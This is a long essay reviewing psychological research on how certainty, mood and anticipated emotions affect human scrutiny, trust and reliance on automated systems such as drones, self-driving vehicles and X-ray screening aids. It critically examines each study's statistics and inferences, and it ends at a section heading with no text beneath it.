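Psychologists who study persuasion call it systematic processing when people judge a message by examining its content, such as the quality of its arguments. They call it heuristic processing when people rely on quick cues, such as the author's status or the number of arguments. Shelly Chaiken and her colleagues suggested that people examine the content only until they are as confident as they want to be. An emotion that itself makes people more confident would therefore lead them to stop examining the content sooner.

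A person buying a used car, for instance, may want to be 98% sure that it has no serious fault. Each inspection would reveal a fault half the time if there were one. If she starts with confidence s, then after k inspections that find nothing, her confidence should be

s / (s + (1 − s) × 0.5^k)

Starting at 90%, she reaches 94.7% after one inspection, 97.3% after two and 98.6% after three, so she stops after three. Suppose a pleasant lunch has made her feel more certain in general, and she starts at 95% instead. She now reaches 98.7% after two inspections and stops. If the car does have a fault, her chance of missing it has doubled from one in eight to one in four. A little confidence from an unrelated source can therefore make her much more likely to miss a fault, even though she still inspects the car and may feel that she has been careful.

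Emotion could also change the level of confidence she wants. If lunch has made the purchase seem less risky, so that 97% is enough, she also stops after two inspections, even though she started at 90%. Both effects lead to the same behaviour, so an experimenter who records only how much people examine can't tell which one occurred.

### Four experiments on certainty

The main evidence that certainty reduces scrutiny comes from Tiedens and Linton's *Judgment under Emotional Uncertainty* (2001). They first tested whether the certainty that comes with an emotion carries over to other judgments. They induced either a high-certainty emotion (disgust or happiness) or a low-certainty one (fear or hope) in 118 people, then asked them for predictions about unrelated matters. Average confidence in those predictions was 5.67 after disgust or happiness and 4.98 after fear or hope. Each group combined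 a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one, so pleasantness doesn't explain the difference.

In the second experiment, 165 people read an essay on grade inflation after feeling either a high-certainty emotion (anger or contentment) or a low-certainty one (worry or surprise). Some believed the author had high status, and others believed the author had low status. The author's status swayed readers who had felt anger or contentment, but not those who had felt worry or surprise. This is what one would expect if the angry and contented readers were judging the essay by who wrote it and the others by what it said.

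The third experiment showed 95 people film clips that induced either disgust or fear, and measured how much they relied on a stereotype when judging someone. They relied on it more after the disgusting clip. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a theory based on pleasantness alone cannot easily explain this result.

The fourth experiment compared sadness about something settled, such as a death, with sadness about something still in doubt, such as a relative's illness. People whose sadness involved certainty paid less attention to whether arguments were strong or weak than those whose sadness involved uncertainty. This is probably the most informative of the four comparisons, because two kinds of sadness differ in fewer ways besides certainty than anger and worry do.

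Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, point out that only one of the experiments included a neutral group. Without that comparison, a difference between anger and worry could mean that anger makes people less careful than usual, that worry makes them more careful, or both. This matters for over-reliance because, if the whole difference comes from worry making people more careful, pleasant confidence in an AI system would do harm only by taking the place of worry.

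The test statistics were also modest, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest study is the last experiment in *Uncertainty Increases the Reliance on Affect in Decisions* (Faraji-Rad and Pham, 2017). In it, 481 people thought of five synonyms for either "certain" or "uncertain" and then rated a set of headphones, whose description included an endorsement from either a world-renowned sound engineer or a part-time DJ at a local club. After thinking of synonyms for "certain", people rated the headphones 5.44 out of 7 with the engineer's endorsement and 4.93 with the DJ's. After synonyms for "uncertain", the ratings were 5.15 and 5.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the same pattern as in Tiedens and Linton's second experiment, although the evidence that certainty changed the effect of expertise fell just short of significance (p = .053).

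The size of the effect is a reason for caution about the original. The engineer's advantage over the DJ was 0.41 points larger after "certain" than after "uncertain", or about 0.36 standard deviations. An experiment with 165 people would detect a difference that size only about one time in five. Real emotions may well change people's sense of certainty more than a vocabulary exercise does, which would have made the effect Tiedens and Linton were looking for larger and easier to find. If not, they were somewhat lucky to find it, and their results probably exaggerate it.

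### The valence account

An older explanation relies only on valence, the difference between good and bad feelings. Schwarz and Clore (2007), in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*, argue that people treat their feelings as information about their situation. A bad mood signals a problem, so people attend to details. A good mood signals that all is well, so they see little need for detailed analysis and rely on habits and general knowledge. In the used-car example, a good mood would mostly lower how confident the buyer wants to be, whereas certainty would raise how confident she is.

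The standard evidence comes from persuasion experiments. In the studies that Schwarz and Clore review, strong arguments persuaded sad people but weak ones did not. Happy people found both moderately persuasive, as if they hadn't looked closely enough to tell the two apart.

This happens even though happy people are capable of effort. Bless and colleagues had people listen to a recorded story about a restaurant visit while marking certain letters on a worksheet. Happy listeners often thought they had heard typical restaurant details that weren't in the recording, which suggests that they were filling in the story from general knowledge. However, they did better than sad listeners on the letter task, which can't be done from general knowledge. They seem to have used the effort they saved on the story to mark the letters.

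Schwarz and Clore conclude that the effect of a good mood is easy to override. It disappeared when experimenters told people to pay attention to the arguments or made them accountable for their judgements, and when people realised that their mood came from something unrelated to the message. The effect of a bad mood should be harder to override, because ignoring a sign of trouble is dangerous. If Schwarz and Clore are right, good moods should matter least where an overseer has specific instructions about what to check.

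Their chapter cites a 1988 experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into a smile. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. The persuasion experiments don't depend on that result, but they date from the same period and deserve some caution too.

The valence and certainty accounts agree about some emotions and disagree about others:

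| Emotion | Pleasant | Certain | Valence account | Certainty account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, contentment | Yes | Yes | Less scrutiny | Less scrutiny |
| Hope | Yes | No | Less scrutiny | More scrutiny |
| Anger, disgust | No | Yes | More scrutiny | Less scrutiny |
| Worry, fear | No | No | More scrutiny | More scrutiny |

Many experiments on mood compare happy people with sad ones. Happiness is pleasant and certain, and most researchers class sadness as unpleasant and uncertain, so these experiments can't show whether valence or certainty explains the results. The headphone study has the same problem. Before the vocabulary exercise, half the participants wrote about a happy time and the others about a typical day. The endorser's expertise made a difference of 0.55 points in the happy group and only 0.05 in the other group. That fits the valence account, but it would also fit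 the certainty account if writing about happiness had made people feel more certain.

Anger and disgust are better tests, and the results for them fit the certainty account better. Griskevicius and colleagues cite several studies besides Tiedens and Linton's in which anger or disgust made people rely more on quick cues. Schwarz and Clore accept much of this. They treat an emotion that involves uncertainty as itself a sign of a problem, and they accept that specific emotions carry more information than "good" or "bad". The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether pleasantness has its own effect when certainty is held fixed.

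Hope would be the other good test, and it is the emotion an overseer is most likely to feel about a system whose output she hasn't yet checked. The evidence on it is thin. Tiedens and Linton used hope in their experiment on confidence but not in those on persuasion and stereotypes. Lu and colleagues could not confirm the theory's predictions about hope and risk, and in the Dutch study of the year-2000 problem, hope had no effect on precautions after controlling for worry.

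### Pleasant emotions with opposite effects

Griskevicius and colleagues raised a difficulty for both accounts by comparing six pleasant emotions with a neutral state. In their first experiment, 398 students wrote about an experience chosen to produce one of the emotions or, for the neutral state, about the last time they did the laundry. They then read nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. None of the emotions changed how persuasive the strong arguments were, so only the weak arguments could show differences between the emotions' effects on persuasion.

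| Emotion | What students wrote about | Acceptance of weak arguments, compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Something funny | Higher (p = .018) |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | Looking forward to something good | Higher, not quite significant (p = .055) |
| Attachment love | Being looked after | Higher, not quite significant (p = .062) |
| Contentment | Feeling full after a delicious meal | No significant difference (p = .23) |
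| Awe | Seeing a panoramic view for the first time | Lower (p = .034) |
| Nurturant love | Looking after a person or an animal | Lower (p = .032) |

Awe and nurturant love made people less accepting of weak arguments, which would be unexpected if every good mood signalled safety. Griskevicius and colleagues argue that awe evolved to help people take in something they don't yet understand, and that nurturant love evolved for caring for children, which requires watching for danger. They also note that earlier experiments usually produced good moods with funny films, gifts of sweets or happy memories, which would mostly produce the emotions that make people more accepting of weak arguments. The older findings may therefore hold for those emotions but not for good moods in general.

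The neutral task may have hidden an effect of contentment, because it left people fairly contented too. In a pretest, people who wrote about laundry rated their contentment at 3.81 out of 6, compared with 5.22 for those who wrote about a meal. The equivalent figures for enthusiasm were 1.26 and 5.11. The contentment result therefore may not be the problem it appears to be for Tiedens and Linton, who used contentment as one of their high-certainty emotions.

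The second experiment tested directly whether certainty explained the differences. Few studies had done this, apart from Tiedens and Linton's third experiment. 337 students read either a short story designed to produce awe, nurturant love, amusement or enthusiasm, or a story about laundry. They then read a weak essay in favour of stricter grading, attributed to a Harvard professor. Enthusiasm again increased acceptance of the essay (p = .042), while awe and nurturant love again reduced it. Amusement increased it, but not quite significantly (p = .086).

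Students also rated how certain the situation in the story was. Awe (5.77 out of 9) and nurturant love (5.41) scored below the laundry story (6.33), as the certainty account requires. But certainty can't explain the effect of amusement, which made people more accepting despite scoring lowest (5.35), or of enthusiasm, which scored about the same as the laundry story (6.43).

A defender of the certainty account can answer part of this. The students' certainty ratings were about the situation in the story, and may not match how sure they felt while reading the essay. Students who gave higher ratings also tended to accept the essay more. This link was significant in the comparison of enthusiasm with laundry, close to significant for awe and amusement, and absent for nurturant love. So certainty may well reduce scrutiny, along with other features of amusement or enthusiasm. This is a weaker claim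 than the one Tiedens and Linton are usually cited for.

Rejecting the essay isn't clear proof of careful reading, either, because the essay proposed lower grades for the students reading it. Griskevicius and colleagues concede that nurturant love may have changed how the students felt about the proposal rather than how closely they read it.

Of the six emotions, anticipatory enthusiasm is closest to *Vorfreude*, the pleasure of looking forward to something like a free afternoon. Students in the first experiment recalled a time when they were looking forward to something good that they knew was about to happen. The effect was small in both experiments, with p-values on either side of .05, but it is some of the most direct evidence that this kind of pleasure makes people accept weak arguments. Enthusiasm did not seem to make students think less. After the second experiment, enthusiastic students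 listed an average of 5.35 thoughts about the essay, compared with 5.12 in the neutral group. More of their thoughts were favourable, which appeared to account for the effect, although that test was also borderline (p = .059). A measure of time or effort could miss this kind of influence, because a person who takes as long as usual to read a document may still use that time to look for things to like.

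### Sure of the answer, or sure of the method

Certainty sometimes makes people do more work. Inbar and Gilovich showed 113 students a film clip that made them either angry or afraid, then asked questions such as when the second European explorer after Columbus reached the West Indies. Most people start from a date they know, 1492, and move forward until they reach one that seems plausible, usually stopping too soon. Angry students moved further from their starting points than frightened ones (d = 0.39, p = .04), the opposite of what we would expect if the certainty that comes with anger made people settle for the first acceptable answer. On the West Indies question, the average answer was 1518 for angry students and 1506 for frightened ones.

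A second experiment with 84 people showed a larger effect (d = 0.66), again with more adjustment after the high-certainty emotion (disgust) than after the low-certainty one (sadness). Emotion had no detectable effect when the experimenters supplied the starting number. Inbar and Gilovich suggest that people stop thinking when they are certain of their answer but keep going when they are certain of their approach.

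This explanation risks making the theory too flexible, since a supporter could use it to explain either result after the fact. The details of the task limit that flexibility somewhat. A person who starts from 1492 knows that 1492 is wrong, so a general feeling of certainty can only make them more confident in moving away from it. A reader of a persuasive essay has a finished conclusion to feel certain about from the beginning. An AI system's completed draft is more like the essay, but an overseer who already has the source file open may be more like the person counting forward from 1492.

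The experiments also do not isolate the effect of certainty. Inbar and Gilovich did not measure certainty and had no neutral group. The clip meant to anger people also frightened them, with an average fear rating of 3.43 out of 8, compared with 4.62 for the clip meant to frighten. Anger and disgust may have increased adjustment because they are energising, not because they make people feel certain.

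### Uncertain people rely on their feelings

The certainty account is often taken to imply that uncertain people examine evidence more carefully. Faraji-Rad and Pham found that they also give more weight to their feelings. In one experiment, 517 people wrote about either something disgusting or a typical day, thought of synonyms for "certain" or "uncertain", and then said how much they would pay for a carton of fruit juice. Among those given "uncertain", people who had written about something disgusting offered $2.55 and the others offered $2.91, even though the disgust had nothing to do with the juice. Among those given "certain", disgust made no significant difference.

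The headphone study produced the same result with a good mood. After thinking about uncertainty, happy people rated the headphones half a point higher than people in a neutral mood did (5.36 versus 4.86), but after thinking about certainty, the difference was only 0.09 points. Uncertainty therefore made people less responsive to the endorser's expertise and more responsive to their own mood. Faraji-Rad and Pham suggest that uncertainty turns people's attention towards themselves, and that feelings seem especially trustworthy because they come from within, but they did not design their experiments to test that explanation.

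These findings are compatible with Tiedens and Linton, because relying on feelings is different from relying on status, but they do limit what uncertainty can achieve. A worried person may ignore a system's reputation and still accept its output because it feels right. The juice experiment also described the product as either healthy or unhealthy, and uncertainty did not significantly change how much this information affected people's offers. The information was too simple to need careful study, so the experiment was a weak test of scrutiny. Still, it does mean that making people uncertain won't necessarily make them use the facts more.

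### Whether emotions have fixed appraisals

All of this research depends on the assumption that anger usually comes with certainty and fear with uncertainty. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion has a fixed pattern. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses learned concepts to interpret bodily feelings in a particular situation, so instances of anger can have little in common besides the name. A person can be furious about a stolen bicycle without knowing who took it, or terrified in a falling plane while being quite sure it will crash.

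Her view also raises doubts about where the patterns came from. Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall times when they had felt a named emotion, so the ratings may describe what people mean by "anger" rather than what caused their anger. Inducing emotions in experiments can be just as imprecise. In a pretest, the story Griskevicius and colleagues used to induce amusement scored 4.35 out of 6 for amusement but also 3.23 for disgust.

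The usual reply is that appraisal patterns only have to hold on average. If most angry people feel more certain than most frightened people, an experiment can detect the effect of certainty despite the exceptions. A better reply is to vary or measure certainty itself instead of relying on the names of emotions. Tiedens and Linton did this in their fourth experiment by comparing two kinds of sadness, and Barrett's theory gives no reason to doubt that comparison.

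But this second reply weakens the case that emotion matters. Faraji-Rad and Pham changed people's feelings of certainty with a list of synonyms, and a pretest found no difference in mood. If certainty can reduce scrutiny without any emotion, then so could a belief, possibly a justified one, that a system is reliable. Emotion matters in its own right only if it makes people more certain than their evidence warrants. The most direct support for that is Tiedens and Linton's first experiment, in which 118 people became more or less confident about predictions unrelated to what they were feeling.

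## Anticipated emotion and trust in studies of vehicles, drones and warnings

In most of the experiments on certainty and mood, people read essays or rated products. For emotion to explain over-reliance on AI, people must also feel good about automated systems, or expect to (premise 1), and trust them more as a result (premise 2). Much of the research on these premises uses versions of one questionnaire, which developed from work on why computer users ignore security advice.

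### From pop-up warnings to drones

Buck, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *The User Affective Experience Scale*, asked people how they would feel if a message about a software update appeared on their screen. Some imagined that they were working on something urgent, others that they were relaxing and browsing the web. The emotion words fell into four groups, and words in the same group tended to get similar ratings: positive feelings, anxiety, hostility and loneliness. Ratings on all four differed between the urgent and relaxed scenarios. Fagan (2017), in *Emotionally and Socially Aware Approaches to Understanding and Changing Users’ Cybersecurity Behavior*, found that updates commonly annoyed and confused people, so premise 1 doesn't hold for all software.

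Later researchers shortened the list to 19 words. In studies of drones and vehicles, the words grouped roughly as follows:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings | Confident, secure, grateful, happy, respectful |
| Anxiety | Nervous, anxious, confused, afraid, freaked out |
| Hostility | Disdainful, scornful, contemptuous, hostile, resentful, ashamed, humiliated |
| Loneliness | Lonely, isolated |

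The list is better suited to studying an irritating pop-up than a tool that someone oversees. It leaves out regret and guilt, which were part of the group of expected feelings that best predicted precautions in the Dutch year-2000 study. It also leaves out hope, pride, relief and the pleasure of finishing early. Studies that use the list can show whether a generally good or bad feeling goes with trust, but they can't test most of the feelings an overseer might have about her own checking.

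*Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), a report to the US Air Force, includes a study of how expected feelings change when more is at stake. In the study, 296 people imagined working with a drone that sometimes crashed without warning and took two minutes to restart. Some imagined it identifying enemies on a battlefield who might actually be innocent civilians. Others imagined it picking out suspected illegal immigrants at a border, or telling whales from seals for a company. Participants rated how strongly they would feel each of 44 emotions, from 1 to 7.

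| Expected feelings | Whales | Border | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness, anger, guilt and similar | 2.88 | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Scorn, resentment, loneliness and similar | 1.86 | 1.95 | 2.27 |
| Happiness, pride, confidence and similar | 3.71 | 3.61 | 3.53 |

Both kinds of negative feeling were significantly stronger for the battlefield than for the whales. The small drop in positive feelings could easily be due to chance. The drone was equally unreliable in all three scenarios, but a missed error would do far more harm on a battlefield. People's expected worry therefore followed the stakes, but their expected pleasure hardly did. If overseers checked less because they expected to enjoy using a system, higher stakes might do little to correct them unless worry also rose. (The scenarios differ morally as well as in their stakes, so some of the bad feeling may have been about killing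 people rather than about relying on a faulty drone.)

Theodore Jensen and colleagues, whose study Khan and Buck also include, measured both expected feelings and trust. They showed 163 people who had never flown a drone a short video about a hypothetical police drone for tracking human traffickers. Participants rated how capable, honest and well-meaning the drone system seemed, and then how they would expect to feel operating it. Positive feelings averaged 4.32 out of 7, anxiety 2.65, loneliness 1.96 and hostility 1.62. This mildly supports premise 1, though the participants had only watched a video.

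People who expected to feel good also tended to think the system more capable (a correlation of .48). The correlations with anxiety (−.30), loneliness (−.28) and hostility (−.26) were negative and weaker. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell whether trust produced the feelings or the reverse. Attitudes to the police could also account for part of the correlation, because people who thought law enforcement agencies had good safeguards expected to feel better operating the drone and rated it as more trustworthy.

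Some of the feelings may not have been about the drone's performance. With other attitudes held fixed, people who considered the agencies more competent expected to feel more hostile. The researchers suggest that these people disliked surveillance and found a more competent police force more threatening.

### A vehicle that crashes or copes

Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, used the 19 words in an online survey of 105 American drivers. Participants first rated their feelings about automated vehicles before being given any information. One group then read that self-driving vehicles have more than twice as many accidents per mile as human-driven ones, and a second group read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which self-driving vehicles could prevent. Everyone then rated their trust. Next, the first group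 watched an automated vehicle fail to detect an overturned truck and crash into it, while the second watched eight clips of automated vehicles handling danger well. Finally, participants rated their emotions again, and then their trust in the situation they had seen.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups after the written information alone (p = .43). The study can't show whether the text changed participants' emotions, because they rated their emotions before reading it and again only after the video. After the video, the groups differed on trust and on all 19 emotions. The table shows some of the averages, with each difference also given in standard deviations.

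| Emotion | After the crash | After the successes | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 5.57 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| Scornful | 4.69 | 3.18 | 0.8 |
| Confused | 4.92 | 3.47 | 0.8 |
| Secure | 3.80 | 4.91 | 0.6 |
| Confident | 4.04 | 5.06 | 0.6 |
| Lonely | 4.43 | 3.60 | 0.4 |
| Happy | 4.08 | 4.84 | 0.4 |

Of the 19 emotions, fear differed most between the groups and happiness least. This resembles the Dutch study, in which worry predicted precautions and hope did not. If feelings affect trust in machines, a lack of fear may matter more than pleasure.

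Some of the ratings suggest a problem with the questionnaire. People who had just watched vehicles avoid collisions still rated themselves about 4.0 out of 7 for feeling humiliated and 3.5 for feeling hostile. A successful lane change seems unlikely to humiliate anyone, and the people who imagined flying a police drone averaged only 1.6 for the whole hostility group. Some participants may have answered carelessly, despite the survey's attention checks. Others may have used one overall impression of automated vehicles to answer every question, which would also explain why a crash seemed to make people lonelier. In either case, the 19 results provide much less evidence than 19 independent results would.

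### Errors and risk information

Three years later the same first author, now spelling her name Avetisyan, ran a laboratory experiment with a different team, reported in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025). They showed 70 people, mostly students and other young adults, recordings of two real rides in automated vehicles. In one, the vehicle couldn't get through a construction zone, the remote support team gave it incorrect guidance, and it didn't clearly explain what had gone wrong. In the other, the vehicle drove smoothly and arrived early. Participants watched both rides in random order and, after each, rated their trust, their sense of risk and the 19 emotions.

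Before the rides, a third of the participants received alarming information about automated vehicles, a third received reassuring information and a third received none. The wording was almost the same as in the online survey, but this time a video on the same theme followed. The information now had a large effect, accounting for 43% of the variation in how much people trusted automated vehicles before they saw a ride.

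This effect seemed to disappear after people watched the rides. On a seven-point scale, trust after the ride with errors averaged 3.22 among people given the alarming information and 3.49 among those given the reassuring information. After the smooth ride, the averages were 5.12 and 5.35. Driving quality made a difference of 1.85 points, while the risk information had no significant effect (p = .745). The researchers conclude that what people saw the vehicle do outweighed what they had believed beforehand.

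That conclusion is probably right about the relative sizes of the two effects, but the test was biased against finding an effect of the risk information. The statistical model held constant how much people trusted automated vehicles just before the rides, which the information had already changed. This is like testing whether a diet lowers blood pressure by comparing only people who lost the same amount of weight. In the raw averages, the reassured group trusted the vehicle about a quarter of a point more after both rides. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish a gap that small from zero.

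Expected feelings may fade in the same way once people see a system at work. If so, these feelings should matter most before people have used a system, or when people can't see how well it is doing, which is often true of AI overseers.

### How much of the effect runs through emotion

Avetisyan and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how far emotion explains the effect of good driving on trust. The method divides an effect into a part that runs through a third factor, called the mediator, and a remainder. The smooth ride lowered hostility by 1.64 points, and among ratings of the same ride, each extra point of hostility went with 0.13 points less trust. The estimated part that runs through hostility is therefore 0.21 points of trust (1.64 × 0.13), or 11.3% of the total effect of 1.85.

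| Mediator | Change from ride with errors to smooth ride | Change in trust per point of the emotion | Trust carried | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +2.03 | +0.52 | 0.87 | 46.7% |
| Anxiety | −1.37 | −0.24 | 0.31 | 17.7% |
| Hostility | −1.64 | −0.13 | 0.21 | 11.3% |
| Loneliness | −0.55 | +0.09 | 0.01 | 0.7% |

"Confidence" here is the researchers' name for the group of five positive words. Its share is more safely read as "about half", because 2.03 × 0.52 is 1.06 rather than 0.87, and 1.06 would give a share of 57%. The paper does not explain the gap. The share for hostility fell just short of significance (p = .051), and the share for loneliness could easily be zero.

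The shares for confidence, anxiety and hostility can't meaningfully be added up to 75.7%, because the researchers fitted a separate model for each emotion and left the other emotions out of it. Someone who felt more confident during the smooth ride presumably also felt less anxious, so the models for confidence and anxiety both include the trust that went with that change. If the questionnaire had measured confidence three times in slightly different words, the three shares would have added up to about 140%. The researchers would have needed to put all the emotions in one model to estimate their combined share.

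### Whether the feelings caused the trust

Even a single share doesn't show that emotion affects trust. Everyone saw both rides in random order, so the experiment is good evidence that the difference between the rides changed people's feelings and their trust. But the experiment didn't change people's feelings while keeping the driving the same. The figure of 0.52 points of trust per point of confidence is only a correlation, though mediation analysis treats it as an effect.

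Suppose that the truth is the other way round, so that trusting a vehicle makes people feel confident and feeling confident does nothing to their trust. Say that the smooth ride raises trust by T points, and that each point of trust adds k points of confidence, plus some random variation. The ride then raises confidence by k × T. If trust and confidence have a correlation of r among people watching the same ride, a difference of one point in confidence goes with a difference of r²/k in trust. The analysis multiplies the two:

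(k × T) × (r²/k) = r² × T

It would therefore give r² as the share of the effect carried by confidence, even though confidence carries none. A correlation of 0.7 would give 49%, close to the share that Avetisyan and colleagues found. The results would be similar if both ratings only reflected people's opinion of the driving.

On this reading, confidence has a larger share than anxiety because the questions about it are closer to questions about trust. "Confident" and "secure" nearly restate trust, since a passenger who trusts a car will naturally say she feels secure in it. When people rated 44 emotions about an imagined drone, their ratings for "trusting" rose and fell with those for "happy", "secure" and "confident". Albayram, Jensen and colleagues followed Ross Buck's theory, in which trust is itself an emotion, alongside gratitude, respect, elevation and appreciation. If trust is an emotion,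 a finding that positive emotion predicts trust is partly true by definition.

In the vehicle experiment, however, "happy" and "grateful" were the words most strongly tied to the positive group, ahead of "confident" and "secure", so the group measures more than a belief that the car is safe. Dropping the two words closest to trust would show how much of the effect "happy" and "grateful" account for on their own, but the paper reports no such analysis.

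Avetisyan and Feng Zhou, the two researchers who worked on both vehicle studies, have in effect interpreted the relationship between trust and emotion in both directions. Avetisian and colleagues called their groups "low trust" and "high trust" and concluded that trust changes emotion, although participants had rated their emotions first. In the second study, three years later, the researchers treated emotion as the cause and trust as the effect. The data from both experiments fit either interpretation equally well. Asking about emotions before trust doesn't help much, because it determines only the order in which people answer.

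Much of this evidence is not about anticipated emotion, either. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the emotions as anticipated, but participants rated how much they had felt each one during the ride, which makes them integral emotions. The questions about warnings and imagined drones are closer to measuring anticipated emotion. Bodily measures give the vehicle results limited support. Participants' hearts beat faster during the ride with errors, which could reflect stress or mental effort, but their skin conductance, another common sign of arousal, did not differ significantly.

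A more basic problem with using either vehicle study to explain over-reliance is that people felt good when the vehicle drove well and bad when it drove badly. Feelings that follow performance this closely would help people trust the right vehicles. Good feelings could explain why people accept wrong outputs only if they persisted, and kept trust high, while a system was making mistakes. Participants also watched recordings on a screen, so they could not take the wheel, and nobody measured whether they would have relied on the vehicle or checked what it was doing.

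Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that future experiments should manipulate emotion directly. Psychologists have done this for trust between people. Jensen and colleagues describe five experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) in which emotions from unrelated sources changed how much people trusted someone. Anger and happiness had more influence than pride or sadness. Emotions had less influence when people knew the other person well or were aware of what had caused their own mood. Avetisian and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lee and Selart in which negative emotions reduced trust only if they came with low certainty. That is hard to reconcile with the effect of anger, which comes with high certainty, so it is unclear which emotions should affect trust most.

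Premise 2 therefore has some causal support, though mostly from studies of trust in strangers. Moods also seem to matter less as people get to know a machine. Khan and Buck cite research in which unrelated moods affected people's initial trust in an automated system, but the effect faded with use. Such moods should therefore affect an overseer's trust less in her third week with a system than on her first day.

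### When feelings and trust come apart

In the police drone study, the researchers made four versions of the video, some of which added information about how well the drone worked or how it worked. People who learned how it worked rated it as more capable and more honest. People who heard about its performance also rated it as more capable, even though this information mentioned occasional screen blackouts. Neither kind of information had a detectable effect on the emotions people expected to feel. This is modest evidence that information can change trust without going through emotion, because if trust depended mainly on feelings about the machine, the two should usually change together. The evidence would be stronger if the people who heard about performance had clearly noticed that information, but they were only slightly more likely to say that they knew how well the drone performed (p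 = .10).

Khan and Buck describe a laboratory game with the opposite result. Fifty-seven people, nearly all of them students, flew a simulated drone over a city and shot at parked enemy vehicles. Players occasionally received a warning that the video transmitter was about to overheat. These warnings were correct 75% of the time for half the players and 50% of the time for the others. Players with the less reliable warnings felt more hostile (2.38 out of 7, compared with 1.81) and more lonely (2.08, compared with 1.49), but they did not trust the drone system significantly less. This result does not support premise 2, although a game with so few players could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

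Half the players in each group also heard, after every warning, whether it had been true or false, along with a "thank you" or a "sorry". The researchers expected this feedback to make people feel better and trust the system more, but it did the reverse:

| Average rating out of 7 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 3.72 | 4.52 |
| Hostility | 2.48 | 1.71 |
| Loneliness | 2.03 | 1.54 |
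| Trust in the system's performance | 4.45 | 5.24 |

Players who weren't told which warnings were false felt better about the system and trusted it more, whether its warnings were right three-quarters of the time or only half. Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to the position of an AI overseer, such as an insurance reviewer who never learns which of the reports she approved were wrong. But the feedback gave players information about errors as well as changing their mood, so the information may have lowered their trust directly.

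The researchers also ran a mediation analysis here, in which positive feelings accounted for 0.52 points of the 0.79-point difference in trust, or about two-thirds. The objections to the vehicle analysis apply at least as strongly, because the emotion questions mentioned the system's performance. Players rated statements such as "I felt happy because the system functioned well", which they could agree with only if they had already judged the system.

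Software that read players' facial expressions gave results that conflicted with the questionnaire. Players with the more reliable warnings showed anger more of the time, although they had reported less hostility. Players who received feedback showed less fear, but their ratings of anxiety did not differ. Either the software misread their faces or the questionnaire missed some of what they felt, and a study using only one of these measures can't show which.

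The game also recorded what players did, which the vehicle studies did not. Neither feedback, the reliability of the warnings, nor players' trust in the system changed how often they obeyed a warning. The rules of the game may explain this. The penalty was ten seconds of blurred video for obeying a warning, thirty seconds for ignoring a true one, and nothing for ignoring a false one. The average penalty for ignoring a warning was therefore 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 seconds when 75% of warnings were true, and 15 seconds when 50% were true. Obeying was the better choice even for players who were annoyed with the system and did not trust it, so trust had little chance to affect behaviour.

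## Whether emotion changes reliance: experiments that measured behaviour

In the drone game, players did best by obeying every warning, so trust could hardly affect what they did. To test premise 3, that added trust raises reliance, fairly, experimenters need a task in which people could sensibly either follow or overrule the system, and they need to record which people chose. To show that emotion starts the process, they must also change how people feel before they use the system.

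### Films and X-ray images

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) showed participants film clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with advice from a fictitious automated aid. At five points, she measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they thought the aid and they themselves were, but she did not measure checking.

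Happier people trusted and liked the aid more throughout the task. Only liking significantly predicted reliance early on, and trust predicted it later. This makes sense because someone who has seen only a few of the aid's answers has little but a first impression to go on. Beliefs about accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. Merritt concluded that decisions to rely on automation may be "less rational and more emotional than previously acknowledged".

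The result for accuracy supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. If people trust an aid because they think it is accurate, and rely on it because they trust it, accuracy will have no direct effect on reliance in a model that includes trust. A perfectly rational person would behave this way. The result for liking is better evidence of emotional influence, but Merritt varied only the films, not liking itself, so people may have liked the aid for reasons that also made them rely on it.

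### The same question fifteen years later

In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Merritt, Lei Shirase (2026) tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people who then used an X-ray screening aid. She measured their trust, their reliance and how they responded to the aid's errors. Emotion had no significant relationship with trust or reliance. People's general propensity to trust strongly predicted their initial trust.

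A null result from an experiment comparing five emotions is hard to interpret unless the sample is very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two emotions, an experimenter needs 98 people in each group, or 490 for all five. The experiment also succeeded in inducing only some of the emotions, so it couldn't test whether the others affect reliance.

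Both studies could be right about reliance if mood has a real but tiny effect on it. Merritt reported that happiness increased liking and that liking predicted early reliance. If a happy film raised liking by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of liking raised reliance by 0.3 standard deviations, the film would raise reliance by only 0.09 standard deviations. An experimenter would need more than 1,900 people in each group to detect that reliably.

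The two studies differ on trust, which happiness raised in 2011 but no emotion significantly affected in 2026. Merritt's model included self-reported mood, and people who say they are happy may rate everything else more kindly, including an automated aid. If that explains part of her result, the effect would be smaller in a comparison of groups that had watched different films. The results may also differ because people were less familiar with automated advice in 2011, since moods seem to matter less as people get to know a machine, but neither study tested this.

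Most likely, mood has a small effect on trust and the earlier study overestimated it, as first studies often do. Shirase's result deserves some weight because the researchers knew the task well and had good reason to expect an effect. A larger replication would be fairly easy, since *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids* (Merritt, Shirase and Foster, 2019) provides X-ray images and a training video that anyone can use.

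### Happy drivers who noticed less

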